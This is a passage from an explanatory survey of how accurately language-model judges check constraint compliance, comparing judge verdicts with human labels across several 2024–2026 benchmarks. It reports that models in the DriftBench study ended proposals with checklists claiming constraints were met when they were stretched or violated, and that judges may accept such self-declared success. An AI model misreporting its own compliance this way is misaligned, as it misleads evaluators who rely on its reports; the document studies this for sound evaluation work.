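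These judges also had a harder task than SEQUOR's because they had to match each of the agent's turns to a rule in a long document. In a manual review, 70% of GPT-5's missed violations were due to choosing the wrong rule, a mistake that a judge can't make when it receives one constraint at a time. The selection of violations also affects detection rates. SEQUOR's violations were deliberate and probably obvious, while a judge had already missed CompliBench's, so neither set shows how often judges detect the accidental violations that models make when they are trying to comply.

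Faulty test items can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a 32-point drop in one judge's accuracy between languages. The drop came entirely from faulty items, even though it persisted when the test grew from 50 items to 500 and a detailed explanation seemed to account for it. In a test built from small edits, comparing the original and altered texts caught a similar fault every time. This is a good reason to add almonds to an existing menu instead of asking a model for a new menu with nuts in it.

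The judge should also grade the unaltered answer twice, because judges sometimes change their verdicts on identical input. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed a five-point scale so that 1 meant excellent. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 looked equally robust, with ratings equivalent to their originals 81% and 82% of the time. But when the scale stayed the same, Gemma repeated its rating 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by 17 points and GPT-5.4's by only four.

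With those precautions, rejecting a judge with a constructed test takes little effort. If the judge still passes the menu after "trout" becomes "trout with flaked almonds", it isn't checking the ban. A judge that detects the almonds does respond to the content, but measuring its rates of false passes and false fails on ordinary menus requires ordinary menus labelled by people.

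## Judges tested against human labels, constraint by constraint

Gold labels for ordinary answers take a lot of work to collect. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues gathered 6,011 answers to 842 instructions from 16 models. Two annotators checked each answer against a list of its constraints, and an inspector resolved their disagreements. About a quarter of the instructions came from benchmarks with their own checking scripts, and for these the scripts supplied the labels instead. The answers were generated to follow the instructions, so the violations are ones that models actually make.

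### How close judges come to people

A separate group of people then labelled the answers again, which gives a human score to compare with the judges' scores.

| Grader | F1 on satisfied constraints | F1 on violated constraints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.801 | 0.151 |

The best judges are nearly as good as people at recognizing satisfied constraints but clearly worse at identifying violations. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.681 on violations. If its precision and detection rate were equal, it missed about a third of the violations, and about a third of those it reported weren't real. For people, both figures would be about a quarter, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably cases on which people also disagree.

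The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and people was smaller for longer conversations than for single messages. For single messages, Gemini 3 Pro's F1 on violations was 0.693 and people's was 0.782. For longer conversations, the figures were 0.688 and 0.710. The gap narrowed mostly because people did worse.

On a second benchmark, newer judges agree more closely with human labels. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, which contains AI agents' research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of their coding sessions, averaging 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled all 2,458 criteria and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and the researchers rechecked every disagreement. Eighteen judges then graded one criterion per call. The table gives balanced accuracy, which Peng and colleagues average over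 types of criterion.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judge matches people on the reports and comes within about a point of them on the coding sessions. If anything, the comparison favours people, because the gold labels come from their own verdicts, including any mistakes that both groups made. The proprietary judges' verdicts date from April and May 2026, so current models may do better.

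Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. They also removed criteria that combined several conditions. Real users' constraints aren't screened this way, so the result doesn't mean that judges now check ordinary constraints as well as people do.

A judge also scores higher on balanced accuracy than on F1 when violations are rare. Suppose a judge is right about 89% of satisfied constraints and 89% of violated ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.89 at any violation rate, but its F1 on violations would be 0.80 if 25% of the constraints were violated and 0.71 if 15% were.

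### A judge that always answers "yes"

MCJudgeBench has 653 constraints from 141 instructions. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write the answers because a small model produces a natural mix of successes and failures. Annotators then labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". Three of them labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

Always answering "yes" would match 85.0% of these labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, matched 85.8%, only five more labels. A judge can find many of the problems and still be no more accurate than always answering "yes". If it labelled 50 of the 98 "partial" and "no" cases correctly but mislabelled 50 of the 555 "yes" cases, its accuracy would still be 85.0%.

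Macro-F1 separates the two because a judge that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0 on each of the two labels it never uses:

$$\text{F1}_{\text{yes}} = \frac{2 \times 0.850 \times 1}{0.850 + 1} = 0.919, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{0.919 + 0 + 0}{3} = 0.306$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro's macro-F1 is 0.598, almost twice as high. Accuracy and macro-F1 can move in opposite directions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, its accuracy fell from 0.855 to 0.836 and its macro-F1 rose from 0.518 to 0.569. An evaluator who chose the setting by accuracy would pick the one that handles the rarer labels worse. Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because a third of it depends on the 33 constraints labelled "partial".

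In IF-RewardBench, annotators marked 74.6% of the constraints as followed, so a judge that passed everything would have an F1 of about 0.85 on satisfied constraints. Half of the 14 judges scored no higher than that, though the comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues compute F1 for each example. The only sign that these judges do more than pass everything is their F1 on violations, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.39.

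A constant answer can also outscore judges on rating scales. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests five judges on HelpSteer2, a collection of answers rated by people. A baseline that always gave the same rating matched the reference ratings more often than any of the judges did. Before comparing judges, an evaluator should calculate the score of a constant answer, which requires only the label counts.

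### What judges let through

When a constraint in MCJudgeBench was only partly satisfied, most judges answered "yes" more often than "partial". They were best at recognizing satisfied constraints, then clear violations, then partial compliance. If yes/no grading counted partial compliance as a violation, this set would have 98 violations, and a third of them would be partial cases, the kind that judges most often pass.

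Peng and colleagues read through the errors of frontier models and found the same fault in these much stronger judges. The judges commonly treated partial evidence as full compliance, or added a demand that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording. If the rubric for the dinner menu asks for a lentil dish with quantities for four, a judge makes the first error by passing "lentil soup" with no quantities. It makes the second by failing masoor dal because the menu never uses the word "lentil".

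The judges tended to make different errors, and these tendencies changed with the material. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini became more lenient, and Opus was the strict one. So an evaluator can't tell from one kind of task whether a judge will be lenient on another.

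*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of both kinds of error for required content. In this benchmark, models write a document from an outline. Most constraints apply to one section, and those that need a judge all require something to be present, such as a topic, a table or a list. People labelled 305 cases after reading only the relevant part of the document. The judges read either that part alone or the full request and the whole document.

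| Judge | What it read | Violations caught (of 78) | Satisfied constraints wrongly failed (of 227) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 4 (5%) | 22 (10%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 10 (13%) | 3 (1%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant part | 49 (63%) | 96 (42%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Relevant part | 28 (36%) | 39 (17%) |
| Qwen3-32B | Relevant part | 48 (62%) | 72 (32%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Relevant part | 33 (42%) | 6 (3%) |

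Both judges passed almost everything when given the whole document. When given only the relevant part, Gemma 4 caught three times as many violations and wrongly failed only three more satisfied constraints. Qwen2.5-32B changed more and began to reject a large share of good sections. Gemma 4 did best overall and became the benchmark's judge, but it still missed 45 of the 78 violations when given only the relevant part.

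Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges make errors on long documents mostly because they fail to find the right passage. I doubt this is the main cause. A judge that couldn't find the required content would normally report it missing, which is a false fail, but most of these judges' errors were false passes. The judges may be biased towards answering "yes", or they may have counted suitable content from a different section. If they counted content from elsewhere, a judge that reads the whole document is in effect checking an easier constraint than the one people labelled.

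The percentages also depend on how the researchers picked the 305 cases. They balanced the sample partly by Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts, so its error rates in particular won't match those in ordinary use. Even so, the results for Gemma 4 are the opposite of what Canaverde and colleagues found, which was that judges almost never missed deliberate violations.

### Required and prohibited content

Of these benchmarks, only one reports judges' results separately for required and prohibited content. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, started with 20,685 criteria from existing benchmarks and had nine open models write the answers. They then used other models to select and label the difficult cases:

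1. Four judges (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) graded each answer against its whole list of criteria. If all four agreed on a criterion, the researchers dropped it.
2. The same judges graded each remaining criterion on its own. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label, and the case went into the Easy set of 2,034.
3. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' explanations. If these two agreed, the case went into the Hard set of 1,452. The researchers discarded the others.

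The table shows how often four judges matched the resulting labels. "Topic" means staying within a subject, such as when every question must be about Greek mythology.

| Judge | Required content | Prohibited content | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.1% | 80.4% | 72.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.8% | 87.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| o3-mini | 80.6% | 83.9% | 78.4% |

Three of the four judges did slightly better on prohibited content than on required content, and GPT-4o did slightly worse, so the table gives no evidence that judges are generally worse at checking for prohibited content. Every judge except GPT-4o did worse on topic constraints than on either of these.

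However, accuracy doesn't show whether judges miss more violations of bans than of requirements. Two judges could both be right about 80% of bans, even if one errs by missing violations, such as almonds in a recipe that must not contain nuts, and the other by reporting false ones, such as counting nutmeg as a nut. Accuracy also depends on the share of violations, which may differ between the columns. The prohibited category includes bans on the letter "e", which a program would check better.

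The labels also limit the comparison. People who labelled a sample of 160 cases agreed with the models' labels on 85% of them (kappa 0.70). A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score about 85% here, roughly the same as gpt-oss-120b.

None of the benchmarks in this section gives separate violation detection rates for requirements and prohibitions. IF-RewardBench's "Content" category combines "must contain" and "must not contain" with constraints on an article's structure. MCJudgeBench and RuVerBench don't separate requirements from prohibitions either, and LIFT's judged constraints are all requirements. An evaluator who wants to compare models on both would have to label a sample of each and measure the judge's errors on them separately.

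### What makes a constraint hard to check

In IF-RewardBench, judges did best on number and format constraints. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style constraints and "situation" constraints, which ask the model to play a character or write within a scenario. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes/no verdict may not suit these two types. They used the Matthews correlation to compare judges with people because, like kappa, it accounts for one label being much more common than the other.

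Judges show a similar pattern on the research reports in RuVerBench. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy was 95.1% on format criteria and 86.4% on logic criteria, which cover chains of reasoning and implied conditions. Many judges also did worse on facts than on format. On coding sessions, judges had the most trouble with criteria about the agent's tool use and obedience to standing rules, since the evidence may be spread over dozens of steps. Checking a ban that covers a whole answer poses a similar problem on a smaller scale.

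RubricEval's judges also had some trouble with format, which seems to contradict IF-RewardBench. This may be because RubricEval dropped every criterion on which four judges agreed, which would have removed most of the easy format checks.

In IF-RewardBench, judges did worse on conditional constraints, and on chains of tasks with separate constraints, than on single constraints or plain lists of them. "Include a lentil dish" needs one check, but for "If any dinner has no meat, include lentils in it; otherwise include a lentil soup," the judge has to work out which requirement applies before it can look for the lentils.

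Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked answers to the same instruction less accurately when a stronger model had written them. MCJudgeBench and RubricEval both use answers from fairly small open models, so judges may be less accurate on a frontier model's answers than they were on these benchmarks.

### Smaller questions, reasoning and repeated votes

A judge can grade answers against a list of constraints or compare two whole answers. Wen and colleagues ranked answers by each method and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the rankings matched the human labels. Grading against the list worked better for every general-purpose model they tested both ways. For Gemini 3 Flash, τ was 0.572 with the list and 0.513 without it, and for GLM-4.6 it was 0.422 with the list and 0.270 without it. People using the list reached 0.755.

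The list helps most when instructions conflict. About a fifth of the instructions with a system prompt came from a benchmark in which the user often contradicts the system prompt, which should take precedence. When judges compared whole answers, most preferred the one that obeyed the user. DeepSeek V3.2's τ on these cases was −0.474, worse than random ranking. If the list contains only the constraints in force, the judge doesn't have to decide which instruction to follow.

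In these tests the judge still received the whole list in a single call, so the results don't show whether separate calls are better. RubricEval compares the two methods. The table gives balanced accuracy for judges that reasoned before answering.

| Judge | Easy set, separate calls | Easy set, one call | Hard set, separate calls | Hard set, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 79.8% | 63.2% | 59.0% |
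| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.0% | 77.2% | 62.8% | 57.6% |

Pan and colleagues report a combined advantage of 7 to 12 points for judging each criterion in a separate call, but the way they built the Easy set exaggerates it. That set consists of criteria on which four judges disagreed when they saw the whole list but agreed when they saw one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so it had already given the "correct" verdict on each of these criteria in a separate call. The gap of 4 to 5 points on the Hard set is a fairer estimate.

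RuVerBench suggests that the effect on accuracy of checking several criteria in one call depends on the length of the material. The effects were small and mixed for research reports, but for coding sessions every judge tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. A week's dinner plan is much shorter than either, so a strong judge could perhaps check for both the lentils and the nuts in one call. A weaker judge may need separate calls even for short answers, as Huynh and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

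Judges did better with reasoning on every benchmark that tested it. On RubricEval, reasoning raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 points, whether the judge saw one criterion or the whole list. On MCJudgeBench, it raised macro-F1 for all four models tested both ways. On IF-RewardBench, switching reasoning off lowered GLM-4.6's τ from 0.422 to 0.284, but lowered Qwen3-32B's by only 0.03.

Taking a majority of several verdicts from the same judge helps less. With five votes, GLM-4.6's τ rose to 0.484, and more votes added nothing. Qwen3-32B's τ barely improved, from 0.285 to 0.296. In RuVerBench, most of the benefit came within three to five votes. Voting averages out random variation, but a judge that consistently fails to connect satay sauce with peanuts will still be wrong in most votes.

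A panel of different models might do better, because their errors mostly differ. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. Peng and colleagues didn't test such a panel.

Peng and colleagues tested stricter and looser instructions on a fifth of their data. A strict prompt, which told the judge to pass only explicit and complete compliance, had much larger effects on coding sessions than on reports. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi was the strongest of the six judges in this test, and its score changed more than those of four of the five weaker judges. The sample was also small, with roughly 29 violations in the coding sessions spread over four types of criterion, so one changed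 verdict on a violation could move the overall score by nearly two points.

The choice of judge can matter more than any of these settings. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same Qwen2.5-7B answers to CFBench prompts. When the judges checked the whole list of constraints in one call without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored the model's compliance at 55% and GPT-4o scored it at 80%. When they checked each constraint in a separate call with reasoning, their scores still ranged from 62% to 74%.

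### How often verdicts change

A judge that is right on average may still give different verdicts on the same answer. Lee and colleagues tested for this in three ways. First, they ran each judge five times on identical input, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to 1. Then they set it to 0 and changed the grading prompt by reordering the constraints, formatting them differently or rearranging the prompt's sections. Finally, they kept the prompt and altered the answers by paraphrasing sentences or rearranging the text. People checked whether these edits left every gold label unchanged and rejected 81 of the 282.

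The table shows the share of verdicts that changed. The first column counts a constraint as changed if the five runs did not all agree. The second gives the chance that a given pair of runs disagreed, which is easier to compare with the last two columns.

| Judge | Any change in five runs | Two runs disagree | Prompt rearranged | Answer paraphrased or reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
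| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 14.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 24.2% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

For the two small open models, randomness changed more verdicts than rearranging the prompt did, but the results for the larger models were mixed. The comparison doesn't include a repeat run at temperature 0 with an unchanged prompt. Some models vary a little even at that setting, so the last two columns may include some random variation.

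Reordering the constraints and making other changes to the prompt altered between 3% and 11% of verdicts, even though the order of constraints shouldn't matter. The changes usually corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, however, 64% of the verdicts whose correctness changed went from right to wrong.

Rearranging the prompt could also break the output format. Counting unreadable replies as changes raises Llama's change rate for rearranged prompts from 10.5% to 27.6%, but barely affects the rates of most other judges.

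Most judges changed their verdicts most often on instructions with only two constraints, and longer lists didn't make verdicts less stable. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list may break the task into clearer parts. Of the constraint types, "faithfulness", which requires an answer to stick to the text supplied, was often the most affected by changes to the prompt or the answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed the fewest verdicts over repeated runs, but its macro-F1 was only 0.585, against 0.637 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. Reasoning raised Haiku's macro-F1 to 0.603 but made its verdicts nearly five times as likely to change over five runs. Evaluators who use reasoning because it detects violations better should therefore grade at least a sample more than once, to find out how much of the difference between two chat models' scores could come from the judge changing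 its verdicts.

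## Human checks of judges in working evaluations

Before publishing compliance rates, an evaluator can have people regrade a sample of the answers that the judge graded. This tests the judge on the same constraints, prompt and answers that produced the scores, which a general benchmark of judges does not do. In one such check, the judge missed most of the violations that people found, while in another, the judges rejected most of what experts accepted.

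### Reciting a constraint and breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models stick to a research brief while a user pushes them to improve their proposal. Its benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 briefs from 24 fields. Each brief has five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample, and three to five "banned moves", such as adding a simulation. Some runs consist of a single request. In the pressure runs, the user keeps asking for more ("Make it more novel", "Add one more component") before the model writes its final version. Seven models produced 2,116 usable runs, including some in which the user only said "Continue" or the model had to review the brief along the way.

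A judge scores how well the final proposal meets the hard constraints. It gives a 4 if the proposal meets all of them, a 3 if it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, a 2 if it clearly violates one, and a 1 or 0 if it violates more than one.

After each of the first five turns, the model is asked in a separate call to restate the objective, the constraints and the banned moves. A run counts as "knows but violates" if the last restatement is at least 80% accurate and the final proposal scores below 4. The brief is still in the conversation, so "knows" means only that the model can reproduce the constraints when asked.

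"Violates" is too strong a word for most of these runs. Every restatement that wasn't cut short passed the 80% mark, so in practice the "knows but violates" measure is the share of proposals that lost at least one point. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 91% of the pressure runs counted as "knows but violates" scored 3, which means a constraint was stretched but not clearly violated. The score doesn't formally cover the banned moves, although 25 of the 234 hard constraints are themselves prohibitions.

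In one run, the brief was to study whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties, excluding counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the cutoff at 1,000 in its first proposal and kept that figure through the final one, where it marked the constraint as met in its own checklist. When asked to repeat the brief after the fifth turn, it correctly gave 10,000. Opus scored the final proposal 3 and described its handling of the population limit as ambiguous. When Opus checked each constraint separately, it marked the limit as violated.

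### The violations people found

Four raters, one of them Kruthof, labelled the constraints in a sample of final proposals as satisfied, stretched or violated. Three of them labelled each proposal, and the median of their labels was the gold label. The raters found at least one violation in 30 of 109 proposals. The judge (Opus for most models, GPT-5.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6) gave a score of 2 or lower to only 5 of those 30, and to 2 of the other 79.

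The judge reported violations in 6% of the proposals, while people found them in 28%. It was correct on about 75% of the proposals, but a judge that never reported a violation would have been correct on about 72%. Its kappa with the human labels works out to about 0.19.

A judge that checked each constraint separately still missed most of the problems that people found. Both people and the judge labeled 486 constraints. People marked 27 as violated and 34 as stretched, while the judge marked none as violated and 26 as stretched. People considered half of those 26 satisfied, so the judge caught only 13 of the 61 problems.

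This makes the low failure rate for prohibitions mentioned earlier (2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources) hard to interpret. Models may find prohibitions easier to follow, or the judge may miss more violations of them. Kruthof doesn't break the human labels down by type, so they don't show which explanation is right.

The human labels are uncertain too. On one set of 55 proposals, the three raters reported 31, 46 and 86 violations. Even on numerical constraints that a program could check, the average kappa between pairs of raters was only 0.46. Using the median limits the influence of one very strict rater, but other raters might well have found more or fewer than 30 proposals with violations.

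The human raters and the judge also read slightly different texts. Models ended their proposals with a checklist of the constraints, which Kruthof removed from the raters' copies so that they would grade the proposal and not the model's claims about it. The judge saw the checklist, which was nearly always favourable. In 229 cases, the checklist included a constraint that the judge considered stretched or violated. The model marked the constraint as met in 223 of these cases, sometimes with a hedge, and never marked it as unmet.

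### Changing the judge and the prompt

Kruthof had both Opus and GPT-5.4 score 1,057 of the single-request and pressure runs. GPT-5.4 gave scores that were 0.535 points lower on average. Most pressure runs scored 3 or 4, on either side of the cut-off for "knows but violates", so a half-point difference greatly changed the rate of "knows but violates" runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate under pressure was 25% with Opus as judge and 80% with GPT-5.4. Across the seven models, the rate ranged from 8% to 93% with Opus and from 42% to 99% with GPT-5.4. Both Opus and GPT-5.4 itself rated GPT-5.4 the most compliant model, but they disagreed about the least compliant.

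The judges did agree on the effect of pressure. The average score fell from 3.77 to 3.45 with Opus as the judge and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. But their agreement doesn't show that they measured the size of the effect correctly. On the 67 proposals that people also rated, the average human score fell by 1.11 points from the single-request to the pressure condition, while the judge's fell by only 0.42. A judge that misses most violations in both conditions also misses most of the increase in violations.

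A third version of the judge was GPT-5.4 prompted to be skeptical. It graded runs by five of the seven models, excluding GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and only half of the runs by Llama and Qwen. The table shows the share of proposals that scored below 3, meaning at least one clear violation. The first two rows are recalculated for the same five models, and the last row covers the 67 proposals from all seven models that people rated.

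| Grader | Single request | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.4, skeptical prompt | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| People | 7.7% | 36.6% |

The skeptical prompt made a bigger difference than the change of judge. It led GPT-5.4 to report violations in more than half of the single-request proposals, while people found them in 2 of 26. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4's totals are close to the human ones, but it may have flagged different proposals. The effect of pressure also varies much more on this measure, from 5 points with Opus to 32 with GPT-5.4, than on the average score.

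### Judges that were stricter than experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. They used a rubric of ten criteria for each research goal, which a language model had extracted from a published paper. To check the results, they had three experts grade two plans for each of 100 machine learning goals, one from the original model and one from the trained model. The experts' majority vote on each criterion was the gold label.

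| Judge | Violations caught | Satisfied criteria wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89–91% | 51–55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96–98% | 66–69% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 95–98% | 71–78% |

The ranges cover the two sets of plans. High detection rates alone don't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that failed every criterion would catch 100% of violations. The reported agreement rates imply that the experts considered about 84% of the criteria satisfied in the trained model's plans, while GPT-5 would have passed only about 25%. Only about one in five of the violations GPT-5 reported would have been real.

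Much of the gap probably comes from the rule for passing a criterion. The judge had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines and fail the criterion if the plan violated any of them. One guideline requires the plan to meet the criterion at all. Others require this part of the plan to be specific, well justified and no more expensive than necessary. If a plan met each guideline 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 32% of the criteria. The experts generally counted a criterion as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

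Goel and colleagues suggest that judges and experts treated partial fulfilment differently, but they didn't test this. The judges recorded a separate answer for the first guideline, so Goel and colleagues could have compared those answers with the experts' labels. The judges agreed with one another more on that guideline (kappa 0.57 to 0.63) than on whether the criterion passed overall (0.37 to 0.42).

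Goel and colleagues had the training grader, a copy of Qwen3-30B, list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, because small models were too lenient. They report that this brought its grades closer to those of larger judges such as Claude 4 Sonnet. But Claude passed only about a third of the criteria that the experts considered satisfied, so closer agreement with Claude may have meant less agreement with the experts.

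The judges and the experts measured a similar improvement from training, despite the difference in levels. The share of satisfied criteria rose by 6 points according to the experts and by 5 to 7 points according to the three judges, who graded all 685 test goals.

Annotators may use a language model to produce their labels without the evaluator's knowledge. Goel and colleagues caught an annotator using one during a pilot, so they added hidden instructions to the guidelines, in white text, to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

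### Judges that matched experts

Judges matched people much more closely in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions from the data company Scale AI. Professionals in those fields wrote its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. For 101 tasks, two experts and three candidate judges marked whether each criterion was present in answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

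| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the judge because it cost less and agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. That standard is reasonable but not demanding. If half of the criteria were present, two graders with a kappa of 0.6 would disagree on one criterion in five.

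To be easy to grade, each criterion had to cover one point, have a true-or-false answer and include all the information needed to check it. In a separate review, other experts approved 93.9% of the criteria. These requirements may explain why the judges did so well, but Akyürek and colleagues didn't compare the criteria with looser ones.

They also don't report false passes and false fails separately. As in Autorubric, faults have negative weights, so a judge that too readily reported items as present would add points for requirements the response didn't meet and subtract points for faults it didn't contain. These errors could cancel out and leave the total accurate.

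### A 2024 test on meal plans

In September 2024, Madmoni, Zait and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses*, which tested judges on open-ended requests for meal plans, daily schedules and workouts with numerical constraints, such as at least 150 grams of protein a day. Gemini 1.0 Ultra wrote the answers, and people edited some of them to control whether they satisfied the constraint. People then labelled 405 cases, 241 as satisfied and 164 as violated.

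The judges had to add up the figures in the answer without trusting any totals it gave. The counts below follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores for six of the eight judges.

| Judge | Violations caught (of 164) | Satisfied constraints wrongly failed (of 241) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 155 (95%) | 3 (1%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 150 (91%) | 24 (10%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 141 (86%) | 56 (23%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 (83%) | 19 (8%) |
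| Mistral 7B | 117 (71%) | 82 (34%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 109 (66%) | 55 (23%) |

In the evaluation by Madmoni and colleagues, both Llama models and Mistral 7B judged a larger share of the violated constraints correctly than of the satisfied ones. Madmoni and colleagues conclude that every judge except GPT-4o was much more accurate on satisfied constraints, but they base this on higher F1 scores, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer label.

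Worked examples made the open models more lenient. After two examples about trip planning, the four Llama and Mistral models passed 218 violations in total, up from 139 without examples. Madmoni and colleagues analyzed the errors of four models and found that most came from faulty reasoning, such as leaving out an item that should have been counted, and no more than about a quarter came from arithmetic.

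They suggest that judges may also accept an answer's description of itself as accurate. A plan that opens with "Here is a 2000 calorie meal plan" could pass a 2,000-calorie limit even if its meals add up to more. They call such phrases "positive distractors" but do not test the idea.

### Why the error rates conflict

The three checks with separate error rates cover almost the whole range of possible results:

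| Check | Violated, according to people | Violations caught | Satisfied cases wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruthof, whole proposals | 28% | 17% | 3% |
| Goel and colleagues, single criteria | 16–22% | 89–98% | 51–78% |
| Madmoni and colleagues, GPT-4o | 40% | 95% | 1% |

The frequency of violations doesn't by itself explain these differences, since it mainly affects accuracy, precision and kappa. Kappa is also a poor guide to which kind of error a judge makes. It was about 0.19 for Kruthof's lenient judge and 0.10 to 0.25 for the strict judges in Goel and colleagues' check, although the two kinds of judge made opposite errors.

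The strictness of the prompt has the best experimental support. Kruthof's skeptical prompt raised GPT-5.4's share of single-request proposals with a reported violation from 5% to 57%. However, Kruthof didn't compare those verdicts with the human labels, so we don't know how many of the missed violations the prompt would have caught. A skeptical prompt doesn't always cause false fails. Madmoni and colleagues also told their judges to be skeptical, and GPT-4o wrongly failed only 3 of 241 satisfied constraints, though their constraints included calorie totals, which leave less room for interpretation than a research design does.

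Differences over partial compliance explain only a little of Kruthof's result. Of the 27 constraints that people considered violated, the judge marked 6 as stretched and 21 as satisfied. It would have marked most of them as stretched if these differences were the main cause. They are a more likely explanation for the strict judges, since the experts there accepted imperfect plans, but this remains untested.

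The choice of raters also matters, because one of Kruthof's raters reported nearly three times as many violations as another on the same proposals. None of these studies had people label the same answers under both a strict and a lenient standard. Doing so would show how much of a judge's apparent error comes from the standard.

Some violations are also easier to see than others. The judges tested for SEQUOR caught at least 98% of violations that models had written on purpose. Kruthof's violations, and most of those in IF-RewardBench, came from models that were supposed to be following the brief. The best judge in IF-RewardBench had an F1 of only 0.68 on violations. The strength of the judge is a less likely explanation for these differences, because GPT-4o caught 95% of violations in 2024, while a check that relied mainly on the much newer Opus 4.6 caught 17%. But the constraints, prompts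 and raters also differed between these evaluations. A direct test would have people rate how obvious each violation is, then compare one judge's detection rates for obvious and subtle ones.

Claims of compliance would be easier to test. If a dinner menu serves trout with almonds but ends with "No nuts: yes", the evaluator can delete that line and have the judge grade the menu again. The same test would work for DriftBench, since Kruthof has released the proposals and human labels. Anyone could remove the checklists and see whether the judge then catches more than 5 of the 30.

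## Biases and instability in judge verdicts

Several things might affect a judge's verdict but shouldn't: the order in which it reads two answers, an answer's length and formatting, the model that wrote it, the numbering of the grading scale, and a checklist in which a model declares its own success. Researchers have mostly measured these biases by having judges choose between two answers or give scores. A judge that checks whether a dinner menu contains nuts does neither, so a bias that distorts a ranking may not affect its verdicts.

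### Which answer comes first

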